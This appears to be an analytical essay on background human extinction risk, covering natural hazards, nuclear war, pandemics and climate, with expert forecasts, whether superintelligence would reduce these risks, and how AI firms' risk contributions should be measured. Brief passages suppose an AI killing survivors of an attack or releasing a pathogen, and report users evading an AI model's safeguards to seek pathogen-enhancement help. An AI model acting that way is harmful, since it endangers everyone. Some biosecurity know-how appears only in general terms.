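*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humanity has already survived to limit how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be. This avoids relying on a list of natural dangers, which might leave some out. If the risk is μ a year, the chance of surviving for t years is e<sup>−μt</sup>. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably below that level as well.

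The often-quoted bound of 1 in 870,000 a year comes from the same calculation for the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old. Setting e<sup>−μt</sup> to 0.1 gives μ = 2.3/t, so a record ten times as long gives a bound ten times as strict. But several human species, including *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, died out during those two million years, so the longer record shows only that at least one line survived. Other evidence suggests that the stricter bound is roughly right. The typical hominin species (humans and their extinct close relatives) lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years, which implies a risk of about one in a million a year.

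A record of survival can mislead, because only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can study its own past. Even if early humans usually died out quickly, anyone doing this calculation would be descended from survivors. To test how much this could distort the result, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled how long early humans needed to become capable of such research.

In their simplest model, a species develops science by chance, with the same probability every year. Suppose this takes a million years on average, while extinction typically comes after a thousand. Most such species die out first, and the few that do develop science do so unusually early, after about a thousand years, so their scientists would find a short history. A history of 200,000 years is therefore still good evidence of a low risk, and correcting for luck raises the bounds on that risk by less than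 a factor of two.

The correction fails only if science could not have developed early. If science always took exactly 200,000 years to develop, every scientist would look back on 200,000 years of human survival, however high the extinction risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because the timing of cultural change has varied so much. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

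The frequency of particular disasters fits these bounds. Asteroids at least a kilometre wide hit the Earth about every 500,000 years, but are probably too small to kill everyone. Estimates for objects several kilometres wide, which might be large enough, range from one every 6 million years to one every 10 million. The second figure comes from *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government.

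Supereruptions, which throw out at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, are much more common. Willis and colleagues estimate that one occurs about every 15,000 years, so a dozen or so have probably happened since *Homo sapiens* appeared, and people survived them all. The Toba eruption in Indonesia 74,000 years ago spread ash over about 4% of the Earth's surface, yet archaeological evidence shows that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

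Humanity's survival record is evidence only about dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk. It cannot rule out a high risk from nuclear weapons, and modern travel may have made natural diseases more dangerous. But the record still limits how high the risk from natural disease could plausibly be. For natural disease to now have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the strictest bound.

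### Nuclear war

A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions more indirectly. Willis and colleagues still consider it unlikely to cause extinction, because neither soot nor fallout, the two most plausible ways for it to reach everyone, would do so.

Cities burning after a nuclear attack would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, an effect known as nuclear winter. If an attacker hit each city of more than ten million people with 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs, the fires would put less than 165 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, even on worst-case assumptions. The asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs put up between 750 million and 2,500 million tonnes. Alan Robock, a leading researcher on nuclear winter, expects that a severe one would destroy civilisation but that "we probably couldn't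 make ourselves go extinct that way".

Covering the Earth's whole land area with a lethal dose of fallout would take about 60,000 one-megaton weapons exploded at ground level. Even then, people in good shelters could survive. The world's arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the late 1980s, but most were far smaller than a megaton, and there are now a little over 12,000. A government could perhaps build an arsenal designed to kill everyone, which the strategist Herman Kahn called a "doomsday machine", but Willis and colleagues think this is unlikely. Their summary is less reassuring than their detailed analysis because it lists extinction through ecological damage as a possible result of nuclear war.

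The most systematic source of probabilities is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It counted any fall in population below 5,000 as extinction, so its extinction figures include cases in which some people survive.

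The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median forecasts for nuclear weapons by 2100:

| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear specialists | 8% | 0.55% |

The specialists' forecast for catastrophe is twice the superforecasters', but their forecast for extinction is seven times as high. The disagreement therefore seems to be more about what a nuclear war would do than about whether one will happen. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter. Others doubted that even a global war would cause one, and suspected that arms control campaigners had influenced the research. Both groups still thought a nuclear catastrophe would very probably leave survivors. Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median forecast for catastrophe puts the chance of extinction,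 given a catastrophe, at about 2% for the superforecasters and 7% for the specialists.

The yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war is the chance of a war multiplied by the chance that the war kills everyone. The mathematician Martin Hellman puts the risk of a large nuclear war at about 1% a year. If one such war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction would be 1 in 100,000 a year, close to the superforecasters' figure. For nuclear war alone to produce the 0.1% a year used in many of the timing models, one war in ten would have to kill everyone. The risk can also change sharply from year to year. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. At those odds, if one war in a thousand caused extinction, that year's risk was at least 1 in 3,000.

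### Pandemics

The worst pandemics have killed a large share of humanity without threatening to kill everyone. Covid-19 killed about 7 million people, and the influenza of 1918 killed between 50 million and 100 million. Willis and colleagues calculate that a disease would kill about 200 million people if it infected a quarter of the world and killed a tenth of those infected. They think this would probably not threaten human existence.

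An engineered disease could be worse. Michael Vermeer's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, in Scientific American, describes a 2025 RAND study he led on whether AI could kill everyone. His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI a conclusive extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone exposed to it. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves.

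Accidental extinction looks very unlikely. RAND's report, which The Sociable quotes, found extinction by nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate climate change implausible unless an actor was "intentionally seeking that outcome". Vermeer adds that the attacker would have to keep working after society began to collapse, to kill the survivors. An AI might manage that, but a human group would have trouble surviving its own attack. However, an attacker could combine methods, so no single method would need to kill everyone.

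There are also biological obstacles. When researchers altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, the new virus did not kill them. Willis and colleagues doubt that the risk of a deliberate pandemic will exceed that of a natural one in the next decade, but expect scientists to overcome many, if not most, of the technical barriers by 2100.

The forecasts for pathogens vary even more than those for nuclear war. In a post written with the institute, Bridget Williams reports that the superforecasters gave a 0.012% chance of extinction by 2100 and the biological specialists 1.01%, more than 80 times as high. Both estimates are below the 1 in 30 that Ord gives for engineered pandemics in *The Precipice* (2020), though his figure is for existential catastrophe.

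The specialists' figure comes from only seven people, and the organisers recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk. The organisers feared that debate might give dangerous information to people who could misuse it, so participants answered in a separate survey, without discussion or written reasons. The two groups gave fairly similar forecasts for particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and attacks with biological weapons. Williams suggests that one group may not have connected its overall estimate to those routes, or that the specialists had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If the specialists did count pathogens released by an AI, part of their 1.01% would not be background risk.

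The superforecasters also judged that the type of pathogen more likely to kill a tenth of humanity was less likely to cause extinction. They put the chance of killing a tenth of humanity at 1% for natural pathogens and 0.8% for engineered ones, but the chance of extinction at 0.0018% for natural pathogens and 0.01% for engineered ones.

### Climate change and technologies nobody has built

Ordinary climate change could cause immense harm, but people could probably still live somewhere. Vermeer expects that survivors would move to new regions, even to the poles if necessary. Willis and colleagues put the chance of warming above 4°C at less than 1%. That is hard to reconcile with a rough 2009 estimate, cited by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, of a 1% chance of 20°C of warming. Warming that severe would make most of the planet uninhabitable.

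However, someone could overheat the planet on purpose. Industry can already make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and Vermeer calculates that releasing a few hundred million tonnes would leave nowhere habitable. That is less than the mass of plastic people make each year, but the producers would have to hide the work from international monitoring.

Mirror bacteria would be a new danger. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left-handed or right-handed forms, but life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that bacteria built from the opposite forms might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Nobody has made such bacteria, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. If the bacteria spread through soil and crops, even isolated communities might not be safe, which would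 remove the main obstacle RAND found to extinction by disease.

Existing hazards and hazards that new technology would create have to be calculated differently. Asteroids and nuclear arsenals threaten people every year, so a yearly rate describes them reasonably well. The risk from mirror bacteria is close to zero until somebody can make them, and could then rise quickly. It also depends on whether people choose to make them, and a world able to ban superintelligence might be able to ban mirror bacteria too.

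### The estimates compared

To compare forecasts over different periods, we can convert them to yearly rates. If p is the probability over a century and the risk is the same every year, the yearly rate is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>1/100</sup>

Ord's 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics over a century becomes an annual risk of 1 − (29/30)<sup>1/100</sup>, about 0.034%, or 1 in 3,000. The tournament's forecasts ran from 2022 to 2100, so their exponent is 1/78. Ord's figures are all for existential catastrophe, and the rest are for extinction unless marked otherwise.

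| Hazard | Basis of the estimate | As published | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All natural causes | Survival of *Homo sapiens* | Upper bound | Below 1 in 87,000 |
| All natural causes | Survival of genus *Homo* | Upper bound | Below 1 in 870,000 |
| Natural causes except disease | Superforecasters | 0.0043% by 2100 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Natural causes except disease | Ord (existential) | 0.01% in a century | 1 in 1 million |
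| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 0.074% by 2100 | 1 in 105,000 |
| Nuclear war | Nuclear specialists | 0.55% by 2100 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Nuclear war | Ord (existential) | 0.1% in a century | 1 in 100,000 |
| All pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.012% by 2100 | 1 in 650,000 |
| All pathogens | Biological specialists | 1.01% by 2100 | 1 in 7,700 |
| Engineered pandemics | Ord (existential) | 3.3% in a century | 1 in 3,000 |
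| Biological warfare | Extrapolation from past conflicts (existential) | 0.00005% a year | 1 in 2 million |
| Climate change | Ord (existential) | 0.1% in a century | 1 in 100,000 |

Only the bounds on natural extinction rest on a long record, though the figure for biological warfare also starts from historical data. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed that the largest conflicts follow the same statistical pattern as smaller ones, then guessed that a tenth of those killing more than five billion people would end in extinction. Their estimate is almost 700 times lower than Ord's figure for engineered pandemics. They warned that historical data leave out the main source of future risk, because technology may let many more people build advanced biological weapons. Ord gave that prospect much more weight. Most of the gap between the two figures therefore comes from disagreement about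 how well the past predicts the risk from biotechnology.

The other numbers are judgements. Forecasters usually begin with how often an event has happened before, but no nuclear war has killed a tenth of humanity. Some used the "rule of three", by which an event that has not happened in n years probably has a yearly chance below 3/n. For the 77 years since 1945, that gives a limit of 3.9% a year, which is too high to be very useful. Others counted near misses and guessed how close each had come to war.

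Extinction forecasts can't be scored by waiting for the outcome, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, notes that participants who did this well tended to give lower extinction risks. The lower estimates might be more accurate, or the superforecasters may know each other's opinions, since they are a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The superforecasters' record of accuracy comes mainly from short-range questions about politics and economics.

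Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views.

Willis and colleagues decline to rank the hazards by probability. They argue that the evidence for several is too thin, and that putting such different processes on one scale would hide more than it revealed. This is a good reason not to trust small differences in the table, but anyone who uses the net-risk test still needs some number for background risk.

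### Which numbers would change the decision

Many of these disagreements make no practical difference. For example, using the bound for our species instead of the one for our genus raises the bound on natural extinction risk over a century from about 0.01% to 0.1%. Both figures are much smaller than the risks of launching advanced AI that most people in the debate have in mind.

At the yearly rates in the table, the superforecasters' figures give a background risk of about 0.1% over a century, and the specialists' figures for nuclear war and pathogens give about 2%. Ord's figures give almost 9% for existential catastrophe, including his allowances for other new technologies. If superintelligence removed all of this risk, a launch with a 1% chance of killing everyone would raise the total risk on the superforecasters' figures but lower it on the specialists'. A launch with a 10% chance would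 raise it on both. Ord's total is too close to 10% to show whether that launch would raise or lower the risk of extinction, especially since his total includes other outcomes.

New technologies account for all but about 0.3 percentage points of Ord's total. The case for treating background risk as large therefore depends on engineered pandemics and unforeseen inventions, where the evidence is weakest.

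Using one source for the risk from AI and another for the background risk can also bias the comparison. The superforecasters gave low numbers for everything, but their 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was still about four times their combined figure for nuclear war, pathogens and other natural hazards. The AI specialists put the risk from AI at 3%, about twice the combined figure that the nuclear and biological specialists gave for their own subjects.

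Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction risk from AI to 1%, and the specialists raised theirs to 6%, when both groups assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. Both groups answered in 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI.

However, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%. Their forecasts for AI and the other named hazards add up to less than half of that. Medians from separate questions need not add up, so the gap may mean nothing. But if the gap is an allowance for dangers nobody has named, the forecasts imply a background risk of about 0.6%, which is higher than the superforecasters' figure for AI.

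## Whether advanced AI would lower the other risks

A high background risk is a reason to build superintelligence only if superintelligence would remove much of that risk. In Binder's model and several later ones, a successful launch removes all of it by assumption. In practice, AI would have to deal with each hazard separately, and it can make some of them worse.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending the species. Let c be the chance that a hazard gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. The probability of extinction is

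p = c × g × e

Halving any of the three factors halves p. Laboratory rules that cut c from 2% to 1% lower p as much as shelters that cut e from 50% to 25%. When one factor is close to 100%, it is usually better to work on the other two.

| Hazard | Prevention | Response | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | Find it early and deflect it | Almost nothing works after impact | Secure food supplies for years of poor harvests |
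| Engineered pandemic | Combat extremism and restrict dangerous information | Detect the outbreak early and contain it | Keep some communities isolated and self-sufficient |
| Nuclear war | Cooperate, and build systems that fail safely | Block escalation at the few points where someone can order a launch | Secure food supplies and keep the ability to rebuild |

AI can strengthen one layer of defence while weakening another. If it made engineered pandemics five times as likely to start, better vaccines and shelters would have to make each pandemic 80% less likely to end in extinction to keep the total risk from them the same.

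### Pandemics

AI is already helping to develop vaccines. The vaccine alliance Gavi, in *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained* (2026), describes the first human test of a vaccine designed entirely by AI, which came from the University of Cambridge. Collins (2026), in *This is a fundamental shift in how we prepare for pandemics*, calls its main ingredient a "super-antigen" that can work against a whole family of viruses, even if they mutate. Governments could stockpile such a vaccine before anyone knew which virus would cause the next outbreak. But it would need much more testing to show that it can stop an epidemic.

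Faster detection could help as much as better vaccines. If cases double every four days, officials who notice an outbreak two weeks sooner have about one-eleventh as many cases to deal with. Software that does nothing except pick out unusual viruses in hospital or sewage samples could give them those two weeks.

The tools that design medicines can also help design pathogens. *Scientists unveil first AI-designed virus* (Weber, August 2026) reports that Stanford scientists used AI to create 16 new viruses that kill bacteria. *AI just created a virus not found in nature* (Kovac) explains that the method could lead to treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections. Some researchers fear that others will misuse it. The scientists used Evo 2, a program that suggests genome designs and is far from a superintelligence.

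*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that about one in a thousand newly designed proteins bound to its target in 2022, and about half did by 2025. A team that wanted ten working proteins would therefore have had to test about 10,000 designs in 2022 but only about 20 in 2025. Kaelber also describes a small company that used AI to redesign the protein coat of a harmless virus so that it carried DNA into 94% of neurons in mouse brains. The company aimed to treat brain diseases, but someone could use similar methods to change which organ or species a dangerous virus attacks.

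Kaelber still expects AI to bring cures before it brings harm. Current tools can modify existing viruses but cannot invent new ones from scratch, and attackers would still need laboratory supplies. On this view, the best protection is the ability to fight known viruses. Kaelber also doubts that slowing down the most advanced general models would do much to prevent biological attacks, because the most important design tools are specialised programs, not chatbots. If so, we could give up superintelligence and still get most of the medicines, though the danger of biological attacks would remain.

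It is hard to tell how many people are trying to use AI for harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company, which makes the AI model Claude, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Kaelber, the report includes five cases in which users hid their countries while asking for help making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. But The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate, since the same biology can lead to vaccines.

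#### What forecasters expect

A 2025 survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises, put numbers on the danger. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, deliberately or by accident. It then asked how the answer would change if AI reached certain abilities. The experts' median forecasts were:

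| Assumption about AI | Chance of such an epidemic in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Neither safeguard requires more advanced AI. One was a set of measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing their models' restrictions, and the other was a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers.

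These forecasts are about large epidemics, not extinction. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would leave more than 99.99% of humanity alive. If one such epidemic in 10,000 led to extinction, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would increase the yearly extinction risk from about 1 in 3.3 million to 1 in 670,000. The true proportion might be higher or lower, and AI could change it. AI that helps beginners would mostly spread the ability to make known viruses, which are unlikely to kill everyone, but AI that helps experts might lead to something much worse.

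Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Later evidence makes it doubtful that the risk had already risen to 1.5% a year as a result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks similar to those needed to reconstruct a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025, including some models without biological safeguards. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

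Before the results came out, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and 12% of the others. Learning the results lowered the median forecast for a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 0.3% forecast is oddly low, because o3 had already passed the virology test by then. The two surveys used different samples and slightly different definitions, but people may also have found the idea of a model passing the test more alarming before it happened than after.

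The trial is weak evidence about today's models, which are much more capable than the ones it used. It also tested only beginners, and trained biologists may gain more because they can ask better questions and notice bad answers. The forecasters thought that if AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, the risk of a major outbreak would rise to 0.7%, which is less than a fivefold increase.

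### Nuclear war

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways advanced AI might promote peace. It could help monitor arms control agreements, and it might be less prone to the emotions and mistaken beliefs that lead governments into war. It might also help rival countries make promises they could not later break.

Only the last of these seems to need anything close to superintelligence. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and inspectors to check each other's arsenals long before modern AI, and software that analyses satellite images could make such checks cheaper. Good advice in a crisis takes broad judgement, but a system could have that without being far more capable than people.

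AI could also make war more likely. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to decide, and a country that feared losing its arsenal in a surprise attack might let a machine decide when to launch. The Soviet Union automated part of that decision with its "dead hand" system. A machine might choose more rationally than frightened leaders, but it could also miss things people would grasp. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argues that an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

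AI could also make it harder to judge which country is stronger. Governments cannot measure AI as easily as they can count missiles and aircraft, so two countries might both expect to win a war. Some analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines or make missile defence reliable, which would leave the enemy unable to retaliate. James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them. But leaders who feared losing their ability to retaliate might fire first in a crisis, even if the fear was unjustified.

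Rendall and colleagues also warn that a race to build superintelligence could cause a war. If leaders believe that the winner will dominate the world, a country that is falling behind has a reason to attack before its rival succeeds. This danger would arise before a superintelligence is launched, while most of the hoped-for help with diplomacy would come afterward.

Suppose again that Hellman's estimate of a 1% chance of nuclear war a year is right, and that one large nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone. An AI race that doubled the chance of war for ten years would add about 0.01 percentage points to the risk of extinction. A superintelligence that ended the danger of nuclear war would take another ten years to offset that increase. Even without the race, ending the danger for a whole century would lower the risk of extinction by only about 0.1 percentage points. Preventing nuclear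 war would save an enormous number of lives, but on these figures it cannot justify launching a superintelligence with a 1% chance of killing everyone.

### Asteroids and supereruptions

People can do most of the work against asteroids without advanced AI. Astronomers have already found the great majority of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and ordinary software can sort through telescope images. In 2022, NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Deflecting a much larger one would be harder. Better telescopes, long warning times and more powerful spacecraft would help, and none of these depends on superintelligence.

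The technology for deflecting asteroids may itself be dangerous. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites Ord's worry that people would also use it for mining or as a weapon, and that these uses would be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it. A superintelligence that made deflection easy could worsen this problem unless somebody controlled who used the technology.

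Nobody knows how to prevent a supereruption, so the defence against one is resilience. *No Place to Hide* (2026) compares how well different parts of the world could withstand eruptions, asteroids, nuclear war, pandemics and other disasters. It finds that no place is safe from all of them. Australia does well against the widest range, but it would still need trade and cooperation with other countries. The things that help in many disasters are mostly matters of geography, farming and politics: isolation, the ability to grow enough food, and good government.

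A superintelligence might discover how to stop an eruption, or how to feed everyone without sunlight. But the total risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below about 0.1% a century, so removing it would justify only a very small risk from AI.

Resilience is useful partly because it protects against hazards nobody has foreseen. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a civilisation that deals well with lesser catastrophes can cope better with threats that could kill everyone, because it will have more resources and better ways of working together.

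### Danger first, protection later

Advanced AI could raise the risk of extinction before lowering it. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year without advanced AI. Suppose also that with advanced AI, this risk rises to 0.3% a year for ten years, because attackers learn to use the new tools before anyone has built defences, and then falls to 0.05%. The table gives the total risk of extinction over different periods, excluding the risk from the superintelligence itself.

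| Period | Without advanced AI | With advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 30 years | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| 50 years | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 7.2% |

The decade of extra danger takes forty years to offset. AI lowers the risk over a century, but a transition risk above about 2.5% would cancel that gain.

It is unclear whether the dangers would come first. Kaelber's prediction that AI will produce cures before harms is plausible for the work companies are paying for now, since they can sell medicines. But defences against a pandemic also have to reach people. Someone designing a pathogen may need only one that works, while a government has to test vaccines, manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them. Rendall and colleagues note that sceptics of rapid economic growth make a similar point, saying that even brilliant ideas take time to get through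 procurement and production. A superintelligence could shorten these delays, but it could not eliminate them by thinking alone.

Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that there is still time to build layers of defence before AI makes biological weapons much easier to develop. Being able to respond quickly might also deter attackers. Societies can partly choose the order in which technologies arrive, and some policies aim to bring the protective ones forward.

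In Bostrom's timing model, the case for launching a superintelligence soon gets stronger as the death rate rises and weaker as it falls. If safety research removes 10% of the launch risk each year, doubling the yearly death rate from 2.5% to 5% raises the acceptable launch risk from about 19% to 33%. So if early AI systems made the world more dangerous, that would strengthen the case for launching quickly, even though everyone would have been better off without the added danger.

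Some of the extra danger will come whether or not anyone builds superintelligence, because the tools for designing proteins and genomes already exist. A ban on superintelligence would not remove that danger and might delay the best defences. But any danger that comes specifically from the race to build superintelligence, such as a war between the leading countries, is a risk of building it.

### Whether success would bring lasting safety

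The idea that humanity could soon become permanently safe is older than the debate about superintelligence. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which people have technology that could destroy them but have not yet learned to control it. If humanity survives this period, it could then be safe for a very long time.

Thorstad argues that much of the case for spending heavily to prevent extinction depends on this idea. If every century carries the same risk r, humanity will survive for another (1 − r)/r centuries on average, which is four centuries if the risk is 20%. At that level of risk, preventing extinction this century would add only a few centuries to humanity's expected future, because some later catastrophe would probably kill everyone anyway.

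In Thorstad's model, reducing this century's risk is worth a lot only if the danger soon passes and the risk stays very low afterward. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries instead, the same cut is worth about a tenth of a century, because humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving that long.

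Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting this unconvincing:

- Humanity may become wiser, but nobody has explained how that would reduce the risk many times over. Even if all countries acted as one, Thorstad thinks this would raise the importance they gave to preventing extinction by at most about twenty times.
- Economic growth may lead people to spend more on safety. But the danger comes mainly from new technology, not from consumption as in Aschenbrenner's early model, and countries tend to leave the cost of global safety to one another.
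- Settlements on other planets would help against asteroids, but a pathogen or a hostile AI could probably reach them too.

Thorstad explicitly sets aside the argument that AI will end the dangerous period, so this criticism does not refute it. The criticism is still relevant, because people who think the present is dangerous usually blame powerful technology, and a superintelligence would presumably invent technology far more powerful than ours. AI would end the dangerous period only if someone kept that technology from killing everyone.

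A superintelligence that governed the whole world might be able to watch every laboratory, stop anyone from building a weapon that could end humanity, and prevent wars between countries. This is the most convincing way for AI to end nearly all background risk, and the one benefit that clearly requires something close to superintelligence. But such a government would also give one system, or the people who controlled it, enough power to oppress everyone permanently. Existential risk includes that outcome, so it could stay high or rise even as extinction risk fell.

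If nobody had that much power, aligned AI might not be enough to keep people safe. Two countries could each have a superintelligence that did what its government wanted, and still go to war. Reliable protection might require both aligned AI and reasonably good global government, and it isn't obvious which would be easier to achieve first.

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct*, Klotz (2026) gives a more general reason for doubt, arguing that general intelligence by its nature creates a risk of self-destruction, which even a well-aligned AI with general intelligence would share. Klotz points out that horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy themselves. But Klotz compares one young species with some of the longest-lived groups of animals, and leaves out the many unintelligent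 species that died out. Humans have also not gone extinct. The argument therefore gives little idea of how dangerous life with a superintelligence would be.

AI does not have to remove every danger to be worthwhile. Bostrom's comparison of life expectancies also works for the whole species. If the extinction risk is δ a year without superintelligence and h a year after a successful launch, a launch with risk R gives humanity the longer expected future if

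R < 1 − h/δ

If superintelligence cut the background risk from 0.1% to 0.01% a year, launching it would pass this test at any launch risk below 90%. Launching it would lower the chance of extinction over the next century only if the launch risk were below about 8.6%. The 90% threshold depends on the lower background risk lasting for thousands of years.

A catastrophe after a successful launch, such as a war, might destroy the AI and the industry that supported it without killing everyone. Survivors who rebuilt civilisation might then have to develop superintelligence again. If each launch carried a 10% risk of extinction, and each success had a 10% chance of ending in such a collapse, the total risk of extinction from these launches would be about 11%. It would be higher if the survivors had lost knowledge about alignment, and lower if they had kept good records. A collapse before the launch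 could also destroy some of that knowledge, even if researchers had solved only half the problem by then.

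## Risk compared with what: the choice of baseline

Most comparisons so far have been between a world that launches superintelligence and one that doesn't. No company makes that choice, because each decides only what it will build, and its rivals make their own decisions.

In an invented example, the chance of human extinction over the next century is 2% if nobody builds advanced AI, 12% if a certain firm stays out and its rivals build it anyway, and 11% if the firm joins them, because its safety work makes the rivals' systems less dangerous. A critic who compares 11% with 2% can accuse the firm of adding nine percentage points to the risk. The firm can compare 11% with 12% and answer, with equally correct arithmetic, that it has removed one point.

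### Four baselines

A baseline is the situation we compare an act with when we say the act raises or lowers risk. The critic's baseline is a world where no one builds advanced AI. That is the right comparison for judging the industry as a whole, or the choices of a group of governments that could stop everyone. When applied to a single firm, it assumes an outcome the firm cannot bring about alone.

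Anthropic's baseline is a world where rivals build advanced AI anyway. Dario Amodei, its head, uses this baseline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that he helped found the company because he believed it could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company.

Another possible baseline is today's level of risk. Suppose the chance of extinction is now 0.03% a year, part of it from AI systems already in use. Over a century, that rate would add up to about 3%. By this measure, the firm raises the risk by eight points if it joins, but the risk rises by nine points if it stays out, because its rivals go ahead. Comparing before with after can show whether life is getting more dangerous, but the firm can't use it to decide what to do, because it mixes the firm's own effect with everything else that changes in the meantime.

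The most important baseline for the firm's own decision is the best option open to it. Suppose the firm could reduce the risk to 10% by spending the same money on safety research, giving the results to every developer and building nothing itself. Joining the race, with a risk of 11%, would then be one percentage point worse than that option, although still better than doing nothing.

| Baseline | Risk at the baseline | Effect of joining (11%) |
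|---|---|---|
| Today's level, continued for a century | 3% | Adds 8 points |
| No one builds | 2% | Adds 9 points |
| Rivals build anyway | 12% | Removes 1 point |
| Best option open to the firm | 10% | Adds 1 point |

The research-only option may not exist in practice. Anthropic warns in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, that responsible developers who stopped while others continued would lose their ability to do safety research. If so, 11% may be the best the firm can achieve.

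A small error could also turn the firm's one-point reduction into an increase. Suppose its own systems add three points of risk, and its influence on rivals is expected to remove four. If that influence removes only two, joining raises the total to 13%. The firm's claim to make the world safer depends on a small difference between two larger numbers, neither of which anyone can measure.

### Ten firms that each lower the risk

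Suppose ten firms are all in this position. The risk is 11% with all ten building and would be 12% if any one of them dropped out, so each firm can truthfully claim to remove one point. The claims add up to ten points removed, but together the firms have raised the risk from 2% to 11%.

The firms' claims don't sum to the total increase in risk because each firm takes the other nine as given. If the firms had entered one at a time, at least one entry must have raised the risk, since it rose from 2%. In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a joint result among members by averaging each member's effect over every possible order of joining. If the ten firms are alike, this method attributes 0.9 percentage points of the increase to each.

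The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a simpler case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes him worse off, given what the other does. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act itself harms no one.

This explains what is wrong with the ten firms as a group, but it is less helpful to one firm deciding whether to leave. If the firm leaves and the other nine carry on, everyone faces a risk of 12% instead of 11%. Whether it should leave depends on whether the others would carry on.

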